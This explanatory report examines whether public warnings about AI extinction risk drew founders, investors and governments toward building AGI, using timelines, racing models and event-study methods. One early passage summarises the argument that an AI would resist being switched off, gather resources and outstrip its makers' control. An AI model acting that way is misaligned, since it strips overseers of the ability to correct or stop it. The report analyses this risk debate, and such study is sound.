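# Do public warnings about AI risk increase investment and interest in AGI? The evidence

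## The claim and the events it is about

Since about 2014, scientists, philosophers, company executives and campaigners have warned in books, open letters and signed statements that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Most wanted companies and governments to slow down or take precautions. Over the same years, the companies trying to build such systems grew from small research groups into some of the most heavily funded firms in the world. Several critics, and some of the people who gave the warnings, think the warnings contributed to this growth, because describing a technology as powerful enough to destroy humanity also makes it sound worth owning. Their claim, called the awareness hypothesis here, is that public warnings about AI's dangers increase the effort, money or government interest that goes into building artificial general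 intelligence.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Usage varies, however. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses AGI for machines that match or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks. The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, complains that people use it for anything from a nearly omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually avoids making things up. So when a company raises money "for AGI", outsiders cannot tell from the term alone what the money will pay for.

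Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that most people in the AI debate use the term to mean only extinction. In this report, a warning is a public statement that advanced AI could be catastrophic, whether made in a book, a letter, a speech or a resignation. Complaints about biased software or unpaid use of copyrighted work don't count. A capability release is the public launch of a new AI system. The best-known example is OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, which *A Race to Extinction*, in Harvard International Review, describes as having taken the world by storm.

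Most of the warnings roughly follow an argument that Swoboda and colleagues outline. Nobody knows how to specify what an AI should aim at, and almost any aim gives a system reasons to keep itself running and gather resources. A system able to improve its own design might quickly outstrip its makers, who could then no longer correct it or switch it off. Anyone who accepts this argument also accepts that superintelligence is possible and would be far more powerful than anything else, so a reader may come away frightened, tempted, or both. Some warnings don't depend on superintelligence. For example, the worry that existing language models could help somebody make a biological weapon gives investors far less to be tempted by.

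### Three routes from a warning to a laboratory

Founders are the first group a warning might influence. Someone reads that AGI is possible and will decide the future, then starts or joins a laboratory, often believing that careful people should get there before careless ones. The usual examples are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI, according to Salon (2024). OpenAI followed in 2015, and Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then check their work at leisure instead of racing. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*,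 said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something was going wrong.

Investors are a second audience. A warning can attract them even if they don't share the fear, as long as it persuades them that the technology will be extremely powerful, since powerful technologies tend to be profitable. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says that talk of existential risk can serve technology companies by suggesting that their products are sophisticated, helping them recruit, and encouraging investment, which feeds a global race for the most powerful systems. It also observes that well-meaning academics and charities can promote corporate interests without intending to. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), AGI differs from ordinary technology fashions because nobody can yet check the claims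 about it, which keeps investors attentive for years. The paper adds that exaggerated dangers add to the excitement as much as exaggerated benefits do.

Warnings could also increase investment through governments. Officials briefed by people hoping for regulation may come to believe that AI will decide the balance of power between nations, and choose instead to fund it, arm themselves with it and try to outpace their rivals. BusinessWorld's newspaper column *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (spring 2023) is an early example of a reader interpreting a warning in terms of arms control. The columnist took up Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with nuclear and biological weapons, noted that the Soviet Union had gone on with germ weapons after signing a treaty against them, and judged a complete freeze on AI research about as likely to succeed as the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal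 of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

These routes require persuading different numbers of people. A dozen converts could be enough to found three laboratories, even if the wider public never heard the argument, but a surge of investment needs many people with money to change their minds. The hypothesis could therefore be right about founders and wrong about investors.

### Who makes the claim

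The fullest version of the claim comes from Landau-Taylor, who works at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis and published his essay in *Palladium Magazine* on 31 January 2025. His "AI Doomers", a label he concedes is rude, are mainly two overlapping groups. The rationalists are readers and writers who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and AI theorist whose Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The effective altruists try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of them came to rank AI among the gravest dangers. Landau-Taylor argues that these groups spread the belief that superintelligence is "achievable and supremely powerful", and so inspired the laboratories they now oppose.

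He supports this with a chain of meetings, gifts and job moves. Peter Thiel, whom he names as DeepMind's first investor, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety in January 2015 at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, and helped found OpenAI months later. Effective altruists invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015, and by his account the movement's leading figures did not publicly criticise those laboratories until 2022. Others have credited Yudkowsky with similar influence, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a February 2023 tweet. This evidence shows who knew whom and in what order things happened, but not whether DeepMind and OpenAI would otherwise have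 found other backers and staff.

Landau-Taylor also says he foresaw this. In 2013, as the rationalists' campaign to raise awareness of AGI was taking off, he asked two of their leaders, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected the campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. He reports that both already knew the objection and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk, and neither struck him as especially interested in the question. This account is one man's memory of private conversations, published some twelve years later by an opponent of the movement's policies. If it is accurate, people inside the movement knew of the danger before any of the famous warnings. Landau-Taylor admits that his forecast was partly wrong. He and others had expected a contest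 like the Space Race, driven by credible foreign projects, but American companies ended up competing with each other for profit.

In the spring of 2026, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, published a rather different account of the same years. According to that article, the field deliberately kept its work away from the public and the press for fear of setting off a race towards superintelligence, and this fear was reasonable because *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, partly motivated OpenAI's founding. Both accounts could be true if the early campaign targeted only scientists, donors and software entrepreneurs, the people who start laboratories.

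Gary Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* widened the charge in March 2026. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), had drafted an essay on the subject the previous summer and regretted not publishing it. He returned to it after the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over whether the military could use the company's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. His complaint is mainly about timing. He argues that people nominally independent of the AI companies gave them "essentially free publicity" by proclaiming that these models would soon change the world, and helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. Their independence matters to the argument because buyers discount what a seller says about its own product, but may not discount the same claim from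 a worried outsider.

Marcus hedges the part about the Pentagon's motives with "perhaps in part", and he only asserts the part about company growth. He also wants more work on AI safety, so he objects mainly to claims that AGI is near, and much less to claims that it would be dangerous. He was answering an essay of 2 March 2026 by Casey Mock, who compared American officials to a six-year-old raised on McDonald's commercials and blamed the quarrel on the story the AI safety community had told for "at least the last three years". New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), which excerpts Mock's essay, puts the start of that story much earlier.

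The most prominent statement of the investor route is older and shorter. In late June 2023 the editors of *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", as quoted by Price. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, they added that the same story feeds a race among nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editors mentioned investment in support of a different argument, that doomsday talk draws attention from harms already under way. Price objected that they dismissed a risk many leading scientists take seriously, when even a small chance of so large a disaster deserves attention. A true warning may attract money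 as easily as a false one, so Price can be right about the risk and the editors right about investment.

Some people who fear AI risk accept much of the charge. *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes two members of LessWrong, the rationalists' online forum, who wrote that their community's ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They added, with a good deal of uncertainty, that they would feel better about a world without the three companies. The economics blogger who quoted them also saw this influence, but congratulated them on it.

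The main doubt is whether the warnings caused the increase in investment and interest. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, accept that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then led to the worry. Other sceptics accept that the warnings inspired particular founders but argue that rival laboratories would have appeared anyway, perhaps a little later.

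### The warnings and their neighbours

The table pairs each of the main warnings from 2014 to 2025 with the closest capability release or business event. Intervals are measured from the date of the warning.

| Warning | Date | What it was | Closest release or business event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 (Britain) | Bostrom's book on how a superintelligent AI might escape control | Google confirms its purchase of DeepMind, 27 January 2014 (about five months before) |
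| Puerto Rico conference and open letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute meeting, and a letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial | DeepMind's Atari-playing system appears in *Nature*, February 2015 (some seven weeks after); OpenAI's launch, 11 December 2015 (eleven months after) |
| Pause letter | Dated 22 March 2023; in the press a week later | Future of Life Institute letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | OpenAI's GPT-4, 14 March 2023 (eight days before); Google's chatbot Bard, 21 March (one day before) |
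| Yudkowsky's TIME article | 29 March 2023 | Call for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs | Bard (eight days before); GPT-4 (fifteen days before) |
| Hinton's departure from Google | Reported 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, leaves so that he can speak freely about its dangers | Google's PaLM 2 model and the wider opening of Bard, 10 May 2023 (nine days after) |
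| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety | The chipmaker Nvidia's sharply raised sales forecast, 24 May 2023 (six days before) |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | Month-by-month scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, in which superintelligence arrives within a few years | OpenAI announces a $40 billion funding round, 31 March 2025 (three days before) |
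| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 September 2025 | Book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI | Nvidia announces plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, 22 September 2025 (six days after) |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | OpenAI's web browser Atlas, 21 October 2025 (one day before); completion of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, 28 October (six days after) |

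Google bought DeepMind before *Superintelligence* was published in July 2014. A Google spokeswoman confirmed the deal on 27 January 2014, and *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an agency report from that day, put the price between $400 million and $500 million, citing other press accounts. The book's success therefore cannot have contributed to the sale or to DeepMind's founding four years earlier. If warnings helped to create DeepMind, they were the older and much less public ones in the essays and small gatherings around Yudkowsky's institute, where Landau-Taylor places the company's first investor.

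The 2015 conference is closer to the event it supposedly caused, the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever went from one to the other within the year, and no product on the scale of ChatGPT came out around then that could also explain the founding. This makes it the easiest case to argue for the hypothesis, though it involved only a handful of people.

The pause letter appeared in 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT's release and about a week after GPT-4's. Its organisers were responding to GPT-4 and asked laboratories not to go beyond it. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published six months later, one camp of critics soon accused the signatories of inflating what current systems could do. The article also reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", and that the letter had deepened public unease and made it normal to voice fears about AI, while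 regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. These developments followed both the letter and GPT-4's release, so their timing alone does not show which caused them.

*Brave (in a) new world*, an article on medical chatbots, lists three more events in May: the report of Hinton's departure on the 1st, Altman's appeal for regulation before a United States Senate panel on the 16th, and the extinction statement on the 30th. The statement's signatories called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Many Americans were worried before the statement appeared, since the release cites a poll in which 61 percent already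 believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

Every warning in the table from 2023 onwards falls within ten days of a release or a large deal. Some of that closeness probably means very little, because by 2023, and even more so by 2025, companies were launching systems and announcing investments so often that a random date would have been almost as close to a release or deal.

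## Why a warning might draw people in

A warning about superintelligence describes a machine that is both powerful and dangerous, and a listener may want the power despite the danger. She may think the danger is exaggerated, or expect the harm to fall mostly on other people. Warnings about most hazards don't have this side effect. Hearing that asbestos causes cancer, for example, gives nobody a new reason to want asbestos. But a superintelligence would be dangerous because it could outwit everyone, and that ability is also the reason to want one.

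### Attention hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), published three years before his *Superintelligence*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Even a general idea can be hazardous, since someone with the right training who hears of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be able to work out the details alone. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea that is already public adds to the risk. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and can't investigate them all, so if the defenders keep talking about viral attacks, he learns that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives.

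AI laboratories fit this account imperfectly. Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm, so he is pleased to learn that a weapon is terrible. A founder or investor wants a working product and would also be harmed by a catastrophe, so fear can hold her back. Bostrom also observed that demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others likelier to replicate it. A warning is only an argument that AGI is possible, whereas a release like ChatGPT lets anybody try a system that seems partway there. The release is therefore probably the stronger encouragement.

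### When a warning attracts and when it deters

Suppose somebody is deciding whether to build AGI or pay for others to build it. She might multiply the value of the prize by her chance of winning it, then subtract her costs and whatever harm she thinks she risks. A warning can change her beliefs about the chances, and it can change the costs. Her expected payoff from building then shifts by about

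V·Δp − s·H·Δd − Δc

V is the private prize, such as money, power or fame, and Δp is the rise in her estimated chance of success. H is the total harm a catastrophe would do, s is the share of that harm she takes into account, and Δd is the rise in her estimated chance that building ends in catastrophe. Δc is the added burden from regulation or stigma. The warning attracts her if the sum is positive and deters her if it is negative, although only people already close to a decision will change what they do. The formula is approximate, partly because a warning can also make the prize look bigger.

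Suppose an investor stands to win $10 billion if an AGI project succeeds (all figures here are invented). A warning persuades her that AGI is more feasible than she had thought, and she raises her estimate of the chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent, which is worth $200 million to her. The total harm from a catastrophe, H, is set at $100 trillion, which is far too low for extinction but keeps the arithmetic simple. She counts only one part in 100,000 of that harm, or $1 billion, as her own loss. The warning also raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which lowers the project's value to her by $50 million. She subtracts another $30 million for regulation and damage to her reputation. Even though she believes the whole warning, the project is now worth $120 million more to her than before.

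Another investor believes the same warning just as firmly, but she cares more about strangers and counts one part in 10,000 of the harm. She therefore subtracts $500 million from the project's value for the danger, instead of $50 million, and the project looks $330 million worse to her after the warning. The break-even share is about 3.4 parts in 100,000. Nobody has measured s, the share of the harm that an investor counts, for a real investor, but there are reasons to expect it to be small. A shareholder in a limited company can't lose more money than she put in, however much damage the company does.

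Economists have built the same neglect into models of competing laboratories. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that a catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's stake, and that each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it adds by moving faster. Harm to anyone outside the industry doesn't enter the calculation. Gan also assumes that three racing laboratories need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and calculates that a common rule on research would lengthen this to 69 months.

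In Gan's scenario, the contest for the commercial prize explains 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Neglected harm explains the rest. These numbers don't estimate anyone's real risk, and Gan studies how fast existing laboratories go, not whether new ones enter. Still, they suggest that the prize and the neglected harm both matter a good deal across the range Gan considers.

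Warnings can also lower companies' costs. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that talk of extinction lets companies appear to want regulation while avoiding rules on "lesser" systems that pose no existential risk. If a warning shifts lawmakers' attention to hypothetical machines, selling today's products costs companies less.

However, a warning that all the competitors believe could deter them more than the formula implies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the firms get too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study is a race. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer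 stable. So selfish firms can restrain each other if both think the danger is large enough. Restraint becomes easier if they count some of the harm to everyone else, and harder if they can hide new capabilities from each other until release.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that when the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster occurs. A campaigner who portrays one laboratory as reckless may therefore give the others a reason to keep racing.

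### The founder who fears someone worse

For founders who want careful people to reach AGI before careless ones, the danger of AGI is a reason to build it. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* includes a sample statement of this position, in which the speaker would ideally shut down every AI company in the world but is building anyway because "I think I'll do it better than the next guy".

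A simple calculation can justify such a founder's decision to enter the race. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The founder thinks her own system would carry a 20 percent risk, and she has an even chance of finishing first. If she enters, the overall risk falls to 25 percent. Unlike the investors above, she has more reason to enter the more she cares about strangers, and a warning that makes the rival look more dangerous strengthens her case. But the calculation assumes that her entry changes only who wins. If competition leads both teams to cut corners, so that the rival's risk rises to 40 percent and hers to 30, her entry raises the overall risk from 30 to 35 percent.

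Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition affects caution. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is skill minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme version of the founder's fear. In this model, more enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most situations adding a team does too.

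Surprisingly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either skill, one in three when each knows only its own, and five in twelve when both know both. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When both teams know both skills, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because if it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Most warnings contain no information about any laboratory's skill, so this result applies mainly to those that estimate who is ahead and by how much.

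It also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the outcome. States that learn each other's capabilities may then discover that they are far apart and compete less. This makes open information safer than private information, unless small leads nearly guarantee victory. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. According to a 1947 Newsweek report they cite, Albert Einstein regretted his part in it and said he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. He had overestimated how close they were, and better information would have removed his fear that they would get the bomb first.

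The plan to build carefully has another weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much of safety research consists of measuring how dangerous a system is, which only helps if the developer will hold back when the results are bad. A developer in a race has strong reasons to continue anyway, and reasons to move staff from safety to capabilities. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The experiment was a simplified game with far less at stake than a founder has, but the result suggests that a careful entrant might become less careful if she fell behind.

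### Profit and silence

One objection is that the profit motive would have drawn the same people in without a warning, because the money in a machine that could do most human work was obvious. The objection is strongest for periods when investors could already see customers paying for AI products. It is weaker for the years when few people with money took AGI seriously, since an argument that it was feasible could then change a lot. The profit motive also doesn't determine who builds AGI or how soon. If a warning only led to a laboratory being founded three years earlier, that would still be an effect, and possibly an important one if safety research needed the three years. But extra investment isn't all harmful. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it could support work on AI's future risks as well as its current problems.

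Another objection is that keeping quiet can also do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, treats the failure to discuss existential risk properly as itself a danger. If AI researchers saw such discussion as an information hazard, they might no longer work together effectively to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom noted that clumsy suppression can also backfire, because an adversary who discovers that people are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. He admitted that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he wrote that one likes to believe the opposite.

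Critics who stay silent about AI risk withhold the reasons for restraint as well as the attractive idea that AI might become powerful. Their silence removes the attraction only for people who wouldn't otherwise hear that idea. Once companies are advertising it themselves, the public hears the sales pitch without the critics' reasons for restraint.

### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, warnings should have had a strong effect on only a few founders. These founders would take the danger seriously and trust themselves more than their competitors, and their own testimony should show it. Investors would care much less about the danger and much more about the chance of success and the threat of regulation. A forecast of imminent superintelligence should therefore attract their money when no government looks likely to act. Warnings about the misuse of current chatbots should,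 if anything, put them off.

Governments are harder to predict than investors. A government presumably counts far more of the harm, since its own citizens would be among the dead, but it may also regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the racing powers, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on safety research. A warning could therefore push a government towards a race if it fears a rival, or towards regulation if it has no realistic chance of leading.

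Timing should matter for all of them. The investor who counted one part in 100,000 of the harm might instead hear the warning after years of public discussion of AGI. She would already think AGI feasible, so the warning would raise her estimate of the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, worth $20 million. If she weighed the danger and the costs as before, the warning would make the project look $60 million worse overall and deter her, though it would once have attracted her. The theory therefore predicts that warnings attract the most people while few have thought about AGI, and fewer once it is widely discussed.

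How late a warning comes depends on who hears it, however. A software investor may know the argument for AGI years before a defence minister does, so the same speech can be news to the minister but not to the investor. A late warning can also contain something new, such as a detailed case that superintelligence is two years away, which may lead even the investor to raise her estimate again.

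## What the data would have to show

To learn whether a warning such as the 2023 pause letter increased investment, a researcher has to estimate what investors would have done without it. The comparison she needs depends on the kind of effect she is looking for.

### Gross, net and early money

Suppose that after a warning some investors put an extra $5 billion into AGI laboratories, while others, worried about regulation, hold back $2 billion they would have spent (the figures are invented). The gross effect is $5 billion, but funding records show a rise of only $3 billion because they combine the two. The net effect also includes restraint that never appears in funding records, such as a safety rule that delays a laboratory's next system by six months. Landau-Taylor's complaint is mainly about the gross effect, but someone deciding whether to sign the next open letter needs to know the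 net effect.

A warning may also change when investors spend without changing how much they spend. If it persuades them to commit $5 billion in 2023 that they had planned to commit in 2024, funding is $5 billion higher in 2023 and $5 billion lower in 2024 than it would have been. A researcher who stops counting in December 2023 would report a large effect, while one who counts through 2024 would report none. Getting the money earlier can still matter, but that is a weaker claim than "warnings added $5 billion to AGI".

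### Why everything rose together in 2023

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, two months after its release (Murray, 2023), and the pause letter followed about two months later. Investors could see the same product as the letter's signatories. A capability release gives investors a reason to spend, the public a reason to search for information about AI, and worried researchers a reason to write open letters, so all three increase together even if no investor reads a letter.

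An invented example shows how a correlation between warnings and investment can mislead. Each major release brings three public warnings and $4 billion of extra investment, and the warnings themselves have no effect. Quarters with no release have no warnings and $10 billion of investment, quarters with one release have three warnings and $14 billion, and quarters with two have six warnings and $18 billion. Plotting investment against warnings gives a perfect straight line on which each warning appears to add $1.33 billion.

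The usual remedy is to compare quarters that had the same number of releases. That doesn't work in this example because those quarters also had the same number of warnings. A researcher needs warnings that came without a release, or releases that came without a warning. She also has to judge how big each release was, since counting releases gives GPT-4 the same weight as a minor update.

Investment can also cause warnings. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, says that "recent months" had seen laboratories locked in "an out-of-control race", and it cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. By the letter's own account, then, the race was under way before it was written. If funding grows by a fifth every quarter and campaigners write whenever the growth alarms them, record funding will follow every letter. The awareness hypothesis predicts the same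 sequence, even though in this case the growth in funding prompted the letters.

Overlapping events also make it hard to identify a warning's effect. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* describes the same problem in public health, where a shocking, widely reported incident often prompts several reforms at about the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. The release of GPT-4 was a similar incident. On 29 March 2023 the press reported the pause letter, TIME published Yudkowsky's article, and, as GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) mentions, the British government released a paper on how it meant to regulate AI. A change in investors' behaviour that week could be a response to any of the three, or a delayed response to GPT-4.

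### Event studies

An event study compares a share's return around a dated event with the return the share would normally have earned. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains the standard version. It starts from the market model, which relates the return on share i on day t to the return on the whole stock market that day:

Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ + εᵢₜ

Rᵢₜ is the share's return and Rₘₜ is the market's. αᵢ is the share's own average drift, βᵢ measures how strongly it moves with the market, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains. The researcher estimates αᵢ and βᵢ from an earlier period, for example the 120 days before the event, and leaves out the event itself so that it can't distort her idea of normal. The abnormal return is the part of the actual return that the model does not predict:

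ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

The cumulative abnormal return adds these up over the event window, from day t₁ to day t₂:

CARᵢ(t₁, t₂) = ARᵢₜ₁ + … + ARᵢₜ₂

For example, an invented AI company might have an αᵢ of 0.05 percent and a βᵢ of 1.5. On the day of a warning, the market rises 1 percent and the company's share price rises 3 percent. The model predicts a rise of 1.55 percent, so the abnormal return is 1.45 percent. The next day, the market falls 0.4 percent and the share price falls 0.2 percent. The model predicts a fall of 0.55 percent, so the abnormal return is 0.35 percent and the two-day total is 1.8 percent. If the daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percent (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average), the two-day total has one of about 2.8 percent. A total of 1.8 percent is then within normal variation, and is weak evidence that the warning pleased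 investors.

For this reason, MacKinlay thinks a test on a single event is unlikely to be useful. His own example pools 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The 189 announcements with good news had an average abnormal return of 0.965 percent on the day, more than nine times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). He could detect a movement of under 1 percent because he averaged so many announcements.

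The table of warnings from 2014 to 2025 has nine entries, but two of them reached most readers on the same day, leaving eight dates. By MacKinlay's calculations, a test of eight independent events would detect a true effect of 2 percent about 81 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 2 percent, and a true effect of 1 percent only 29 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 percent, which he considers roughly right for a window of several days, the chance of detecting the 2 percent effect drops to 29 percent. Studying twenty AI companies would provide far fewer than twenty independent observations, because a warning reaches the shareholders of every AI company at once, as does any other technology news that day.

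The method also depends on several assumptions that warnings tend to break. One is that the researcher knows when investors got the news, but the pause letter reached most of the press a week after the date it carries. Widening the window to cover both dates would make an effect much harder to detect. For 50 securities and a true effect of 1 percent, MacKinlay puts the chance of detection at 94 percent with daily returns, 35 percent with weekly returns and 12 percent with monthly ones. Another assumption is that the news surprised investors. MacKinlay reports that event studies of new regulation have often disappointed because politicians debate it for months and prices adjust during the debate. Similarly, Yudkowsky had been publishing his argument for many years before it appeared in TIME.

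The researcher must also assume that nothing else moved the shares during the window. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on any stock exchange in 2023, so she has to use large listed companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, whose share prices depend on much besides AGI. An abnormal return also measures only the net effect on shareholders' expected profit, which combines the attraction of a warning with the fear of regulation. A rise after the pause letter could mean that investors had become more excited about AGI, or that they expected a pause to protect the companies already ahead.

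Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show how to work with a small number of dates. They track US bond yields around 18 major model releases by five laboratories in 2023 and 2024. To estimate what chance would produce, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random "placebo" dates. For most of the government bonds, the median fall in yields was more than 0.1 percentage points. For the 30-year bond, fewer than 4 percent of the placebo sets gave a result that extreme. But the movements were only more consistent in direction than usual, not larger, and the two economists had expected the reverse.

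Their inference requires release dates to be as good as random. They argue that laboratories may release a model when the engineering is finished, whatever the bond market is doing. They also check that their results survive without 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The same assumption is indefensible for the pause letter, whose signatories were reacting to GPT-4. Because the letter came eight days after GPT-4, a fairer placebo would be the eighth day after other releases. Only the two releases of 14 March fall within ten days of a warning in the table, so the other sixteen could show what markets usually do about a week after a release with no famous warning nearby. But even if the rise on the letter's day were larger than all sixteen, it would rank first by chance one time in seventeen.

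Andrews and Farboodi's model also implies that we can't tell from bond yields whether a warning frightened investors or made them more optimistic. Extinction and limitless plenty affect bonds in the same way, because in both cases money saved for later loses its value.

A study can also pool many days of news, which avoids relying on one date. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market? (2026)* uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk, published from 2016 to 2025, to build daily measures of news about different kinds of risk. It then tests whether firms' returns reflect their sensitivity to each kind. But such articles cover much more than warnings about AGI, and reporters write more of them when companies release new systems, so releases remain a confounder.

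### Interrupted time series

Venture funding and search traffic have no market model, but researchers can compare each with its own past. An interrupted time series estimates the trend before an event, extends it, and measures how far later observations depart from it. The extended trend stands in for the counterfactual. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method with a regression that, with time after the event counted from the event itself, looks like this:

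Yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Xₜ + b₃(t − t₀)Xₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the outcome in period t, such as quarterly AI funding, and t₀ is the period of the event. Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. b₀ is the starting level, b₁ is the trend before the event, b₂ is the immediate change in level, and b₃ is the change in slope. Suppose funding starts at $10 billion and grows by $0.5 billion a quarter, and a warning comes in quarter 8. If b₂ is $3 billion and b₃ is $0.2 billion a quarter, then in quarter 12 the old trend would have reached $16 billion but the fitted line is at $19.8 billion, so the estimated effect in that quarter is $3.8 billion.

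Lopez Bernal and colleagues' example is the Italian ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems, with at least 600 cases in each month, they found a fall of 11 percent. Conditions were good because the ban had a clear starting date, evidence from elsewhere suggested that heart health would improve quickly, and the monthly numbers varied little. Even so, they name a possible confounder, a new blood test that Italian hospitals had been adopting since 2000.

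They also advise against using lung cancer as the outcome, since it can take a long and variable time to follow from smoking. Warnings can also take a long and variable time to affect founders. A student might read an essay about superintelligence in 2006 and start a company ten years later, and no regression on dated warnings would connect the two. The method suits quick reactions such as searches. Funding lies in between, because investors may take months to negotiate a deal.

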